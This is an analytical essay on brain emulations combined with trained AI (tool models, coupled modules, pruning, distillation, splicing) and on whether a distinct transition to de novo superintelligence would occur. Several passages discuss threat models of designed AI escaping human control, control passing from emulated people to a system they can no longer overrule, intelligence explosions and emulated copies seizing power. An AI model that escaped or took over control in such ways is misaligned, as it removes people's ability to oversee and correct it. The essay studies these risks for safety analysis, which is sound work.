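# Hybrids of brain emulation and artificial intelligence, and whether a sharp second transition exists

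## Brain emulation, designed AI and the argument for getting emulations first

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, meant to reproduce its internal causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. In the usual proposal, technicians chemically preserve a person's brain, slice it, image the slices in enough detail to show individual synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and build a program from the images. The procedure destroys the brain. If the copy is good enough, the program has the person's memories and desires.

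Nobody has emulated a human brain. Large language models are de novo AI, meaning artificial intelligence that people design or train without copying any particular brain. A few writers on AI safety make the emulation-first argument, which holds that obtaining emulations before de novo AI would lower the total risk from advanced AI, because a copied human is a more familiar thing to trust with power than a mind with unknown goals. Capable de novo AI already exists, so the argument now has to be about obtaining emulations before de novo AI becomes strong enough to escape human control.

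Emulated researchers could build that kind of AI themselves. Writers on the subject therefore usually expect a second transition, from a world run by emulations to one dominated by de novo superintelligence, meaning designed AI far beyond the best human minds. A hybrid is a system whose behaviour depends on both emulated brain parts and designed or trained parts. If emulations turn into hybrids by small steps, there may be no second transition.

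### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal workings can differ. An emulation produces those outputs by implementing the target's own causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". The distinction goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

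They illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

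How much detail an emulation needs is an open empirical question. A modeller can treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires (a point neuron), model its branches separately, or go down to individual molecules. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a "minimal brain emulation" in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report. The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synaptic connections (a connectome), include different cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. "Nearly all" means 95% of neurons on the website and 90% in the report, which suggests that the threshold is partly a convention. A model that meets these criteria counts as a candidate, and its faithfulness, meaning how well its predictions match the living brain, is measured separately.

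Nothing on that list requires the model to learn. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, most demonstrations so far keep synapse strengths fixed. Such a model can process information but cannot form new memories, and its behaviour may stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. The emulation-first argument requires a copied person who can work for years.

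Several current projects sound closer to brain emulation than they are. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set roughly how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how likely the blocks were to connect. Within those limits, the program drew the connections and their strengths at random. To save memory, it can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random-number seed instead of storing them, which works only because the wiring wasn't copied from a particular person's brain.

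The phrase "digital twin" causes similar confusion. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a trained model that predicts how human brains respond to sights and sounds. Stanford University plans to train another on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Under the definitions above, these are simulations, and neither copies a person. *Virtual brain models* reserves the term for a copy that reproduces one individual's brain dynamics. That is closer to copying a person, but the models it describes treat the brain as a set of regions joined by fibre tracts, which is far too coarse to hold anyone's memories.

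No human brain emulation exists as of December 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and that people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Even a complete map would not be enough, because a simulation built from a connectome runs under assumed dynamics; *Connectomes* calls it "a twin of the wiring". This gap between map and emulation remains even for the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a map of the complete male fly brain, but Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* corrects viral claims about a virtual fly. Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes that fly as a work in progress. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests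 that a human brain simulation is a few decades away.

### Borrowing from brains without copying one

Neuromorphic AI lies between emulation and language models. It borrows the brain's working principles without copying any one person, and is strictly speaking a kind of de novo AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) describe its history and set out a programme for further work in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the layered organisation of the visual cortex, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used that finding to develop convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition. A more recent example is a camera whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen, much as a retina does, instead of sending whole frames.

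Zador and colleagues contrast this programme with most of today's investment, which goes to transformers (the architecture of large language models) trained on huge fixed datasets. The difference is one of degree, since they trace the attention mechanism in transformers to a principle of cortical processing. Emulation differs in kind from all of these because it copies a particular person, whose memories and wishes the copy may or may not preserve. A neuromorphic system could learn the way a brain does without having any particular person's values.

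### The argument and its four premises

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, makes the case in its plainest form. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, sets similar benefits beside a list of doubts. The argument needs four premises:

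1. A faithful emulation keeps the scanned person's values.
2. People can test, copy and speed up emulations.
3. Emulations would handle the building of de novo AI better than biological humans would.
4. That building is a separate, later event, which emulations can recognise and prepare for.

The claim that a faithful emulation would keep a person's values is nearly true by definition. What a person cares about depends on how the brain works, so a model that fully reproduced those workings would care about the same things. But *Superintelligence 27* raises the possibility that an emulation could be good enough to do paid work and still lack the fidelity that human values require. The 2026 memo identifies the weak point as the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, which neuroscientists understand much less well than the rules by which neurons fire. Small chemical differences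 can matter, since common antidepressants alter emotional processing and benzodiazepines impair memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might reason coherently and still gradually become unlike the original person, as people sometimes change on long-term medication. Even a perfect emulation would keep any faults in the person's values.

The greatest advantage of emulations seems to be how thoroughly they can be tested. An operator could repeatedly start the same person from the same saved state, vary the situation and see what the person does, which nobody can do with a biological employee. Once a version works well, copying it costs little beyond the hardware. Salamon also argues that the speed of emulations could allow more time for safety research. If the leading project were four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its emulated researchers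 ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of working time for that research.

The memo's figure for speed is far lower. A detailed brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every processor has to finish its share of one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step must fit into 10 microseconds, but updating the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds on the set of chips the memo assumes. The estimated maximum on current hardware is about five times human speed, at which a four-year lead would give emulations twenty years of working time. That would be valuable, but not fundamentally different from the advantage of a well-funded human institute with a head start.

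Speed is only one reason to think that emulations would build AI more carefully. Salamon also expects copies of one person to coordinate more easily than rival laboratories do, and expects people who might live indefinitely to take fewer risks with the future. These are guesses about psychology, and she notes that the same features could be dangerous. An authoritarian government could keep restoring its workers to the moment when they were most loyal, and a clan of copies could seize power. The memo gives other reasons to doubt the premise. Researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human head, and nobody knows how even a trustworthy person would behave after waking up as software.

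Salamon never states the fourth premise explicitly, but the talk relies on it, because centuries of preparation help only if the event being prepared for has not already happened.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe if the world goes straight to powerful de novo AI. Let *e* be the probability of catastrophe as emulations arrive, and *s* the probability of catastrophe in the second transition, given that the world survived the arrival of emulations. Getting emulations first lowers the total risk only if

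*e* + (1 − *e*)*s* < *a*.

If *a* were 20% and *e* were 5%, *s* would have to stay below about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the general point holds: getting emulations first adds a danger, and it lowers the total risk only if it makes the later transition to designed AI safer by more than that. Familiar values and repeatable tests are reasons to expect a small *e*. A small *s* depends on emulations being better at building AI and able to see the transition coming. *Superintelligence 27* tentatively reaches a similar conclusion, that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition but the overall effect is unclear once a second is included.

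The argument for getting emulations first assumes that emulation research will produce emulations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes emulation as a route to AGI that is independent of progress in machine learning, but progress in AI is not independent of emulation research. Salamon names three inputs to emulation (computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and concedes that all three also speed up brain-like AI. A programme that set out to copy people could therefore produce neuromorphic AI before any emulation, reversing the order the argument calls for.

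### An engineer with a memory module

Suppose the sequence does begin. An emulated engineer designs computer chips, and she forgets things as easily as she did when she had a body. Her employer adds a trained network that exchanges signals directly with the emulated neurons she uses for recall. At first it only retrieves part numbers. The firm keeps training it based on how well her designs turn out, and it gets better at supplying useful thoughts when she needs them, while her own synapses adapt to the help. A year later, the network provides most of what comes to mind when she makes a decision, including whether to let it plan as well as remember.

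She is now both a hybrid and an enhanced emulation, able to do more than the scanned person could. Nobody set out to build a de novo AI at any point that year, so there was no launch to postpone and no obvious moment for the safety review. If most emulations change the way she did, the fourth premise fails.

The first premise is also weaker, although nobody edited her values. If training rewards finished designs, the network may come to bring deadlines to her mind more readily than old doubts about safety, and she will decide differently while sincerely holding the same convictions. Her employer's tests of the original emulation no longer apply to the system doing the work. Supporters of emulation have long recognised this danger. Salamon warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast", and *Superintelligence 27* notes that the behaviour of modified emulations is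 harder to predict.

A defender of the argument can answer that the firm should keep an unmodified copy of the engineer and have that copy review the enhanced engineer's decisions, or should limit the module to looking things up. Either measure would help but would also reduce output, and a competitor that skips both gets the faster engineer. The example is invented and shows only that the fourth premise can fail, not how often it would.

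### Three senses of "sharp"

Whether the engineer went through a sharp transition depends on whether that means an abrupt change in what the systems can do, how they work internally, or who makes the decisions.

A transition is sharp in capability if the abilities of the leading systems rise much faster than before, for example from matching one good laboratory to outperforming all of them within a few months. On this measure, *Superintelligence 27* predicts that the second transition will be comparatively mild, because emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared. A smaller jump should be easier to control but is also easier to miss, which counts against a premise that relies on emulations recognising the transition.

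A transition is sharp in design if systems built on copied brain dynamics give way to systems without them, with few intermediate forms. An inspector could in principle check for this by examining the software, regardless of what the systems can do. The engineer's case is not sharp in this sense, because all her emulated neurons are still running and the trained network beside them grew gradually.

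A transition is sharp in control if the power to make important decisions passes quickly from one group or system to another, for example from emulated people to a designed system whose choices they can no longer overrule.

A jump in capability, a break in design and a change in who decides can each happen without the others. Running the same emulations on much faster chips would sharply increase capability without changing the design or who makes the decisions. The first system that emulations built from scratch might be weaker than they were and wholly under their supervision, so only the design would change sharply. The engineer's network could end up making her decisions without any leap in ability or any date on which one kind of system replaced another.

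Getting emulations first is meant to reduce a danger that is mainly about control. A jump in capability or a visible change in design is useful to emulations as a warning only if it comes while they can still act on it.

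## Four ways to combine an emulation with other software

An engineer could give an emulation a separate AI system to consult, couple a trained network to its neurons, remove or replace parts of it, or join parts of it to something else. These approaches differ in which signals pass between the components, what needs training, and how much of the scanned brain keeps running. Nobody has a human emulation to test them on, so the evidence comes from living brains, small simulations and theoretical arguments.

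### A tool model on the other side of a screen

A tool model is a separate AI system that an emulation consults through ordinary language, screens or commands. A developer trains the tool beforehand, and the emulated person learns to use it by practice, as an office worker does. Nobody edits the emulated neurons. Living people already use tool models every day, so the emulation is the only part that does not exist yet.

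Even this arrangement needs designed software between the brain and the screen, because an emulated brain has no eyes or fingers. Zanichelli and colleagues call this missing part embodiment. A program has to turn sights and sounds into activity in emulated neurons, much as a cochlear implant does for a deaf person. It also has to turn activity in the motor areas into movements of a robotic or virtual body.

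Researchers disagree about how closely that body must match the original. Learned movements fit the limbs a person had, and hormones shape mood and drive, so a faithful copy might need a detailed model of the old body. But people lose limbs and organs without losing their memories or character, which suggests that a generic body would be enough if the emulation can adapt to it. For someone who mostly reads and types, a generic body seems adequate. Either way, a working emulation needs some designed software from the start.

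The weakness of a tool model is that little information passes through the screen. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine an economist who would benefit from a physicist's knowledge. Some connections between the two fields are visible only to someone who knows both deeply, and the economist can't ask about a connection he has no reason to suspect. Feeding images and text straight into the sensory areas of the brain would not fix this. The neurologist Serruya, who considers the idea in *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017), expects it to make the experience more immersive but not to automatically increase computing ability.

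### A module coupled to the neurons

A coupled module is a trained network that exchanges signals with emulated neurons directly, rather than through words. It reads the electrical pulses, or spikes, of some neurons and triggers spikes in others.

Serruya's own proposal instead links a living brain to emulated regions, for patients whose injuries have cut one part of the brain off from another. Implanted electrodes would count the spikes of individual neurons over windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds and pass the counts to neurons in the model, whose activity would trigger stimulation of the patient's brain. He arrives at a lower limit of 840 neurons by taking about 180 distinct areas of the cortex, removing the third that surgeons probably can't reach, and allowing seven neurons for each of the rest. He expects a good link to need thousands or tens of thousands, but probably not millions.

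Someone then has to decide which of the patient's neurons connect to which of the model's. Signals from the patient's motor cortex could go to the model's motor cortex, or to the model's version of the spinal neurons that motor cortex normally drives. The next step is calibration. The patient performs standard tasks that activate known brain networks while the model adjusts its connections, and the clinician keeps the settings that improve the patient's performance.

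Serruya also suggests that a model "seeded" in this way could eventually be disconnected from the patient and run by itself, with its own sensors. Nobody has tested this, and it is doubtful that the result would be a copy of the patient. He calls the model a whole brain emulation, but he would build it from standard cortical circuits and shared connection maps, without scanning the patient's own synapses. It is closer to neuromorphic AI tuned using one person's brain activity. Spike counts from tens of thousands of neurons give a model much more information than a diary would, but they still leave out nearly all of the wiring.

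Training a coupled module poses a particular difficulty. The trainer knows what behaviour she wants, but not which pattern of stimulation will produce it. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (2018) proposes a solution that uses two networks, and Bryan, Jiang and Rao (2022), in *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function*, tried it on a simulated brain. They took a published model of the circuits that monkeys use for grasping, in which three groups of 100 artificial neurons turn the sight of an object into muscle movements, and damaged it by removing neurons or connections. The repair then took two steps:

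1. One network learned to predict the muscle movements that would follow from any combination of brain activity and stimulation.
2. A second network, the co-processor, chose the stimulation. The error in the predicted movement passed backwards through the first network, whose weights stayed fixed, and into the co-processor, whose weights changed.

The simulated brain recovered 75–90% of the way towards healthy function. It had only three hundred simplified neurons, far fewer than a person has, and the researchers describe a significant gap between their simulation and a living brain.

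Much of that gap comes from working with living tissue. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) notes that time and safety restrict how much stimulation anyone can try on a brain, and that a device may lose its advantage if it reacts too slowly to the brain's activity. Neither limit applies to software in the same way. An operator could pause an emulation while the module computes, and could run thousands of trials on copies. The prediction network might also be unnecessary. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulators that pass errors backwards through the neuron equations, though abrupt spikes complicate the method. Coupling should therefore be much easier with an emulation than with a patient, if the emulated person and each copy agree to it.

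### The exocortex

Sotala and Valpola describe an exocortex, an artificial extension that integrates with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts do with each other. They assume that most of the cortex runs variations of a single algorithm, that neuroscientists understand that algorithm well enough to build something compatible, and that the cortex already has ways to move information from one area to another.

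They rely on a mechanism called biased competition. Each cortical area receives input with several possible interpretations, and signals from neighbouring areas help one of them win. When areas across the whole cortex influence each other this way, they tend to settle on the same object or event, which is roughly what paying attention means. An exocortex would take part in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the cortex for each to affect which interpretation wins in the other.

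The number of connections needed depends on the goal. Sotala and Valpola suggest at least millions, by comparison with the 200–250 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Serruya's figure is lower because he wants a useful medical device, whereas they want a single mind. The difference is enormous for a living brain, since the devices Sotala and Valpola survey had at most hundreds of contacts, but for an emulation a million extra connections only mean more data to handle.

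Once the two are connected, each side has to learn what the other's signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more probably months or years. Functions could then gradually move into the exocortex as the old brain aged, and the person might not notice, because people have no sense of where in the brain their thinking happens. The evidence that functions could move this way is mixed. When surgeons route signals from the eyes into the hearing area of a young animal's brain, that area learns to represent sights. But an adult who loses the area for colour vision can stay colour-blind, because the rest of the cortex has already specialised. Deeper parts of the brain would need separate replacements.

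An emulation doesn't age, so its original parts would keep working beside the exocortex until someone had a reason to switch them off.

### What coupled devices have done so far

The closest existing devices are memory prostheses for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. *Memory Prosthesis* describes a chip that bridged a damaged connection between two parts of a rat's hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. The chip recorded incoming spikes, used a fitted model to predict how CA1 should respond, and stimulated it accordingly. The rats succeeded at a memory task more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than 50% without it.

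Researchers have since used similar models in monkeys and a few people. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review a trial in which eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury scored about 35% higher on a memory test. They caution that nobody has shown how far this improvement extends to larger groups or other tasks.

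A live model computes each burst of stimulation from what the brain is doing at that moment. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested fixed patterns instead. They recorded 14 epilepsy patients looking at pictures, derived a firing pattern for each of five categories, such as animals or tools, and later played the matching pattern back as the patient studied a new picture. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improved almost twice as often as it got worse. The results were better in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The researchers attributed the uneven results to inaccurate patterns. Direct coupling therefore works in people, but on a tiny scale and with some risk of harm.

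### Pruning and distillation

An operator's strongest reason to remove parts of an emulation is the cost of running it. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, which would rent for about $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

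Memory, rather than arithmetic, limits a human brain emulation. Because most neurons fire only a few times a second, a program can save a great deal of computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. But it still has to store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones, and a human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. Their states take up several petabytes, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory.

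Better hardware may not remove the problem soon. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024 and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold, but memory only 540-fold.

Pruning means removing parts of an emulation that a given job does not seem to need. It adds no new join or signals, though the remaining neurons receive fewer inputs and may need retuning. According to the memo, deleting the weakest 50–90% of synapses might cut memory use by a factor of two to ten, but nobody has validated this on a biologically detailed brain model. The memo's central cost estimate of 20,000 chips already assumes moderate pruning, so the emulation it describes is missing some of the person's synapses. Without pruning, the estimate is about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour.

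Distillation means training a network that takes less compute to run to reproduce the behaviour of an emulation or one of its regions. A distilled region still exchanges the same spikes with neighbouring regions, because they depend on them. Engineers train the replacement on recordings of the original region's inputs and outputs. It reproduces the region's input–output behaviour but not its internal wiring, so it is a simulation by the definitions given earlier.

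The rat chip is a small example, since its fitted model replaced a connection that the rat had lost. Serruya describes a more complete replacement. Researchers kept nerve tissue from a lamprey alive in a dish, connected it to a small mobile robot, and derived equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs. They could then discard the tissue and run the equations on hardware. He warns that such equations may fit only the conditions under which researchers recorded the tissue. Existing human devices don't go this far. According to *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output, not just bypass damage.

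How easily an emulation can be distilled depends partly on what the trainer can record. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the spikes crossing the borders between them provide a huge amount of training data. If the trainer can use only what the emulated person says and does, the data arrive orders of magnitude more slowly.

The cost of distillation also depends on how long the copied behaviour has to last. The memo's guess is that a few seconds of behaviour could be distilled at a modest cost compared with making the emulation. The trainer can start from any saved state, run the emulation briefly, and repeat. To teach a network how someone's beliefs and memories change over six months, she may need to run the emulation for six months to get a single example. The same running time would give about 1.6 million ten-second examples. At human speed and $40,000 an hour, the six-month run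 would cost about $175 million. Running a person through all that experience to produce training data also raises an obvious moral problem.

In principle, the network could learn long-term changes without long runs if it were taught how synapses change as well as how neurons respond. But synapses change very little in a few seconds, and small errors in predicting those changes would build up over millions of repetitions. Researchers are only beginning to measure accuracy over much shorter periods. One of the most advanced benchmarks, for models of young zebrafish, tests predictions of 30 seconds of brain activity. Copies that need little computation and behave convincingly over short periods will probably come well before anyone can show that such a copy would still resemble the person a year later.

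### Splicing

Splicing means joining parts of different emulations, or placing part of an emulation inside a designed system. Sotala and Valpola point out that if one computer ran the brains of two people, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be no different from adding a connection within either brain.

Making the connection useful is harder, because Albert's cortex has never received signals from Bob's and would have to learn what they mean, as with an exocortex. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people could learn a standard interface once and then use it with strangers, like a shared language. They expect a full connection to produce one stream of attention with access to both sets of memories. They reason that surgically cutting the fibres between the halves of a brain seems to leave two streams, so joining two brains should do the reverse.

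An employer might prefer a smaller operation that takes only the part of Bob's brain that holds a skill and copies it into another person's brain. Both people would otherwise continue as before. Sotala and Valpola think this might transfer memories and skills without all of Bob's desires, but they leave open how far knowledge can be separated from preferences. Because the brains would be software, an operator could easily try many splices on copies and delete the failures, though the people copied might object.

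Splicing an emulation to a designed system also requires training a translator between spikes and the numbers that system uses. Serruya sketches a drone linked to an emulated fly brain, which is linked to an emulated human brain, with new artificial circuits to coordinate them. Researchers have joined fly connectomes to trained networks, but splicing exists only in theory for human brains.

### One engineer in five stages

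*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes to an enhanced mind without a biological core. People could gradually replace parts of a living brain, or scan the brain and then enhance the copy. The chip engineer from the earlier example took the second route, and her employer can enhance her much further.

In stage A she is a complete emulation with a tool model. She types questions about circuit layouts, reads the answers and decides what to do with them.

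In stage B the firm couples the memory module described earlier to the neurons she uses for recall.

The firm reaches stage C when it tries to reduce its bill. It deletes her weakest synapses, along with circuits for smell and walking that chip design doesn't seem to need. It confirms that her designs are as good as before but checks little else.

In stage D, the firm distils her brain one region at a time. It records the spikes that enter and leave her visual areas, uses them to train a network that takes less compute to run, and replaces those areas with the network. It then does the same for language and long-term memory. Each replacement passes a test that lasts a few minutes.

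One region at the front of her brain is hard to distill, because it is valuable for judgements that take months to prove right or wrong. In stage E, the region is spliced into a new system that the firm has trained on thousands of finished chips. The system handles planning, memory and writing. When it has two promising designs, a translator turns them into spikes, the region responds, and a second translator turns the response into a score. The system uses that score as one input among many.

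The costs below apply the memo's figures to invented proportions. They cover only the emulated parts, not the trained networks, and assume that cost falls in proportion to the number of synapses in memory.

| Stage | Construction | What still runs of the scanned brain | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tool model | Everything | $80,000 |
| B | Coupled module | Everything, with synapses adapted to the module | $80,000 |
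| C | Pruning | Half of the synapses | $40,000 |
| D | Distillation | A tenth of the synapses | $8,000 |
| E | Splicing | One region, with 0.5% of the synapses | $400 |

The emulated part costs about as much as a human specialist only in stage E, so a firm that cares mainly about price has a reason to continue to that stage. It need not follow the stages in order, though. The memo's central estimate already includes pruning, so the first emulation that anyone can afford to run may start closer to stage C than to stage A.

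## The view that the second transition is a distinct event

The chip firm ended up with a mostly designed system that no one had set out to build. Most writers who take the emulation-first argument seriously picture a sharper transition, in which someone, probably a team of emulations, deliberately builds a different kind of machine. Bostrom analyses emulation this way, as do Salamon and Shulman. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts the same sequence and argues that it is still the safer one.

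### The ceiling on an emulated brain

Eth argues that starting with the architecture of a human brain limits how capable an emulation can ever become, and that de novo AI has no such limit. He allows that tweaks might make both more capable than any living person, but he expects de novo AI to improve faster and end up further ahead.

An emulated person would keep some of the human brain's limits. Neurons are slow, so the brain does most of its work in parallel, and anything it does within a second takes perhaps a hundred sequential steps. Faster chips would run those steps sooner but wouldn't add more of them to each thought. People can hold about four things in mind at once, and their copies would have the same limit. Better scanning wouldn't remove these limits, because it would only make the copy more like the original.

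The obvious way around these limits is to change the design, but brains look hard to redesign. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part breaks another. By contrast, Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that developers can build a designed AI to be easy to understand and modify, and that the AI could even read its own design documents.

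Hybrids count against this argument. Sotala notes that both emulations and AIs could acquire new modules for tasks that people never evolved to do. One example, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" that would perceive software as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. Two programs that do the same job in different ways would look alike to it. An emulated programmer with such a module could do things that no brain can do. If new modules can keep extending what emulations can do, it isn't obvious why anyone would need to design a mind from scratch.

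A formula that Sotala quotes for another purpose shows what would still hold her back. Amdahl's law gives the benefit of adding processors to a computer. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

The same calculation applies to a hybrid if *f* is the share of the work that the designed part takes over and *n* is how much faster it does that share. Suppose a module takes over 90% of the engineer's work and does it almost instantly. She then works about ten times as fast, and making the module faster cannot speed her up much further, because the other 10% still runs on emulated neurons. To work a hundred times as fast, she would have to cut the emulated neurons' share of the work to 1%. This limit does not apply to a system that never has to wait for emulated neurons.

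The ceiling argument therefore still applies when modules are added, but the ceiling rises gradually as the emulated share shrinks. An intact emulation and a fully designed system could differ enormously in capability even if developers moved from one to the other in small steps.

### Build it or stop

Salamon's central claim is that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it sooner, so a world with emulations ends up with either AGI or a lasting halt to AGI research. She regards totalitarian rule, human extinction, and an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in ability as AI improves itself, with or without human control) as stable outcomes, but not an economy run by hard-working emulations.

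A lasting halt seems unlikely unless one group holds a great deal of power. A ban would have to bind every team with enough computers indefinitely, and a single defector could end it. Rulers who could restore every worker to a loyal saved state might be able to enforce a ban, but that much control would be undesirable.

According to Eth, Bostrom also argues that people who develop emulations first would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, because de novo AI, the more powerful technology, would still be to come. If they developed de novo AI first, they might still develop emulations later, but the weaker technology would add little danger by then.

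It seems right that emulations probably wouldn't remain the most capable minds for long. But that is compatible with almost any route from one kind of mind to the other, including the engineer's. In the same talk, Salamon suggests that operators could try out variations on emulated brains, as evolution did with biological ones, and copy whichever version worked. She also worries that competition would erode values if people could engineer job skills separately from the rest of a mind. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon expects emulations to monitor "less humanlike" generations of AGI, which sounds more like a series of steps than a single launch.

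### Whether the second step would be milder

Bostrom's main reason for expecting a milder second transition is that emulations would be fast and numerous by then. He gives this only modest weight, because the new AI could still be far more capable than they are. The argument is stronger if the emulations are also cleverer than most people, which they might be if the first people scanned were exceptionally able.

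Salamon's reason is more about how emulations would do research. They would speed up whenever computers did, so to them the computers would never get faster. At a thousand times human speed, a month-long training run would seem to take 83 years. With so much time to think between experiments, emulated researchers could rely more on theory and less on brute force. At the 2026 memo's maximum of five times human speed, the same run would seem to take only five months, so the way they did research would change much less.

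Eth hopes emulations could also teach human values to de novo AI. An AI might learn those values by observing people and receiving feedback on its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply far more feedback per day. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about a thousand times faster than people. At the memo's prices, however, an hour's worth of an emulation's judgement would cost at least forty times as much as a senior professional's, so a developer who wanted more feedback would do better to hire people.

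The assumption that emulations would be numerous has the same problem. A thousand of them would need about 20 million H100-class chips and cost $40 million an hour. Hardware may eventually become cheap enough, but the developers of de novo AI could buy the same hardware and might need much less of it. Sotala cites estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ calculations per second for running an upload. The estimates he cites for a mind that can use any working algorithm include 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴. The lowest upload estimate is ten thousand times the higher of those two figures.

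The lower figures are old guesses, but the direction of the difference is plausible, and it poses a problem for Bostrom's argument. Emulations become plentiful only once computing is cheap. If de novo AI arrives then, it can immediately draw on far more computing than it needs. *Superintelligence 27* predicts that this surplus, called hardware overhang, would make an intelligence explosion faster. If de novo AI arrives earlier, there may be too few emulations to supervise it.

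Bostrom doubts that a milder second transition would make up for the risk of the first, so his case for promoting emulation is narrow. It appeals most to someone who is pessimistic about humans controlling AI, worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world of many rival powers, and expects emulation and de novo AI to arrive at about the same time by default. If one were likely to arrive well before the other, extra funding would be unlikely to change the order.

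*Superintelligence 27* adds that emulations might arrive abruptly. One plausible reason is that an emulation may be useless until it is complete, and then it is a trained worker whom anyone with the file can copy.

Eth is much less worried about the first transition, because the world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none has taken over. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. He also expects the messiness of the brain to slow self-improvement, which would give people time to stop a dangerous emulation. Existing people can't make a thousand copies of themselves, which weakens the comparison, but at 20,000 chips per copy, an early emulation couldn't easily do that either.

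Eth thinks that most of the danger lies in the second transition, and that the main benefit of emulations is that they would be better at handling it. He argues that if a fast and carefully chosen team of emulated researchers couldn't build safe de novo AI, biological researchers would be even less likely to succeed.

That is a fair comparison only if both teams work under similar conditions. Eth concedes that the economy Hanson predicts would be more competitive than today's. Firms might skip safeguards they felt unable to afford, and markets would select emulations for profitability rather than ethics. (Hanson himself expects emulations to give way to designed software by degrees.)

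At present, Bostrom's doubt looks better founded than Eth's optimism. Several benefits Eth expects depend on very fast emulations, and Hanson's typical emulation speed is about two hundred times the memo's maximum. Much cheaper and faster hardware would strengthen Eth's case, but it would also bring back the overhang problem.

### Eth's J-curve

Eth summarises his view of the different kinds of AI in a graph. The horizontal axis shows how similar a system is to a human brain, and the vertical axis shows how safe he expects it to be. The graph combines two effects:

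- A line slopes downwards because brain-like systems tend to be messier, which makes it harder to align them with whatever values their designers choose.
- A curve slopes upwards because a system that is especially similar to a human brain already contains human values.

Together they produce a J-shaped curve that starts with de novo AI on the left, dips at neuromorphic AI, and rises to its highest point at emulation. Bostrom had already argued that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three, because it would be messy without having human motives such as compassion.

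Eth plotted no data. The curve is a drawing of his argument, and he acknowledges that dividing AGI into only three types is a simplification. A formula with invented numbers makes it easier to see what the shape depends on. Let *x* be similarity to a human brain, from 0 to 1, and let safety be

*S*(*x*) = 1 − *x* + 2*x*⁴.

The −*x* term represents the growing mess, and the 2*x*⁴ term represents human values, which add almost nothing until the system is very similar to a brain. De novo AI scores 1 and an emulation scores 2. A system halfway between them has the lowest score, about 0.63.

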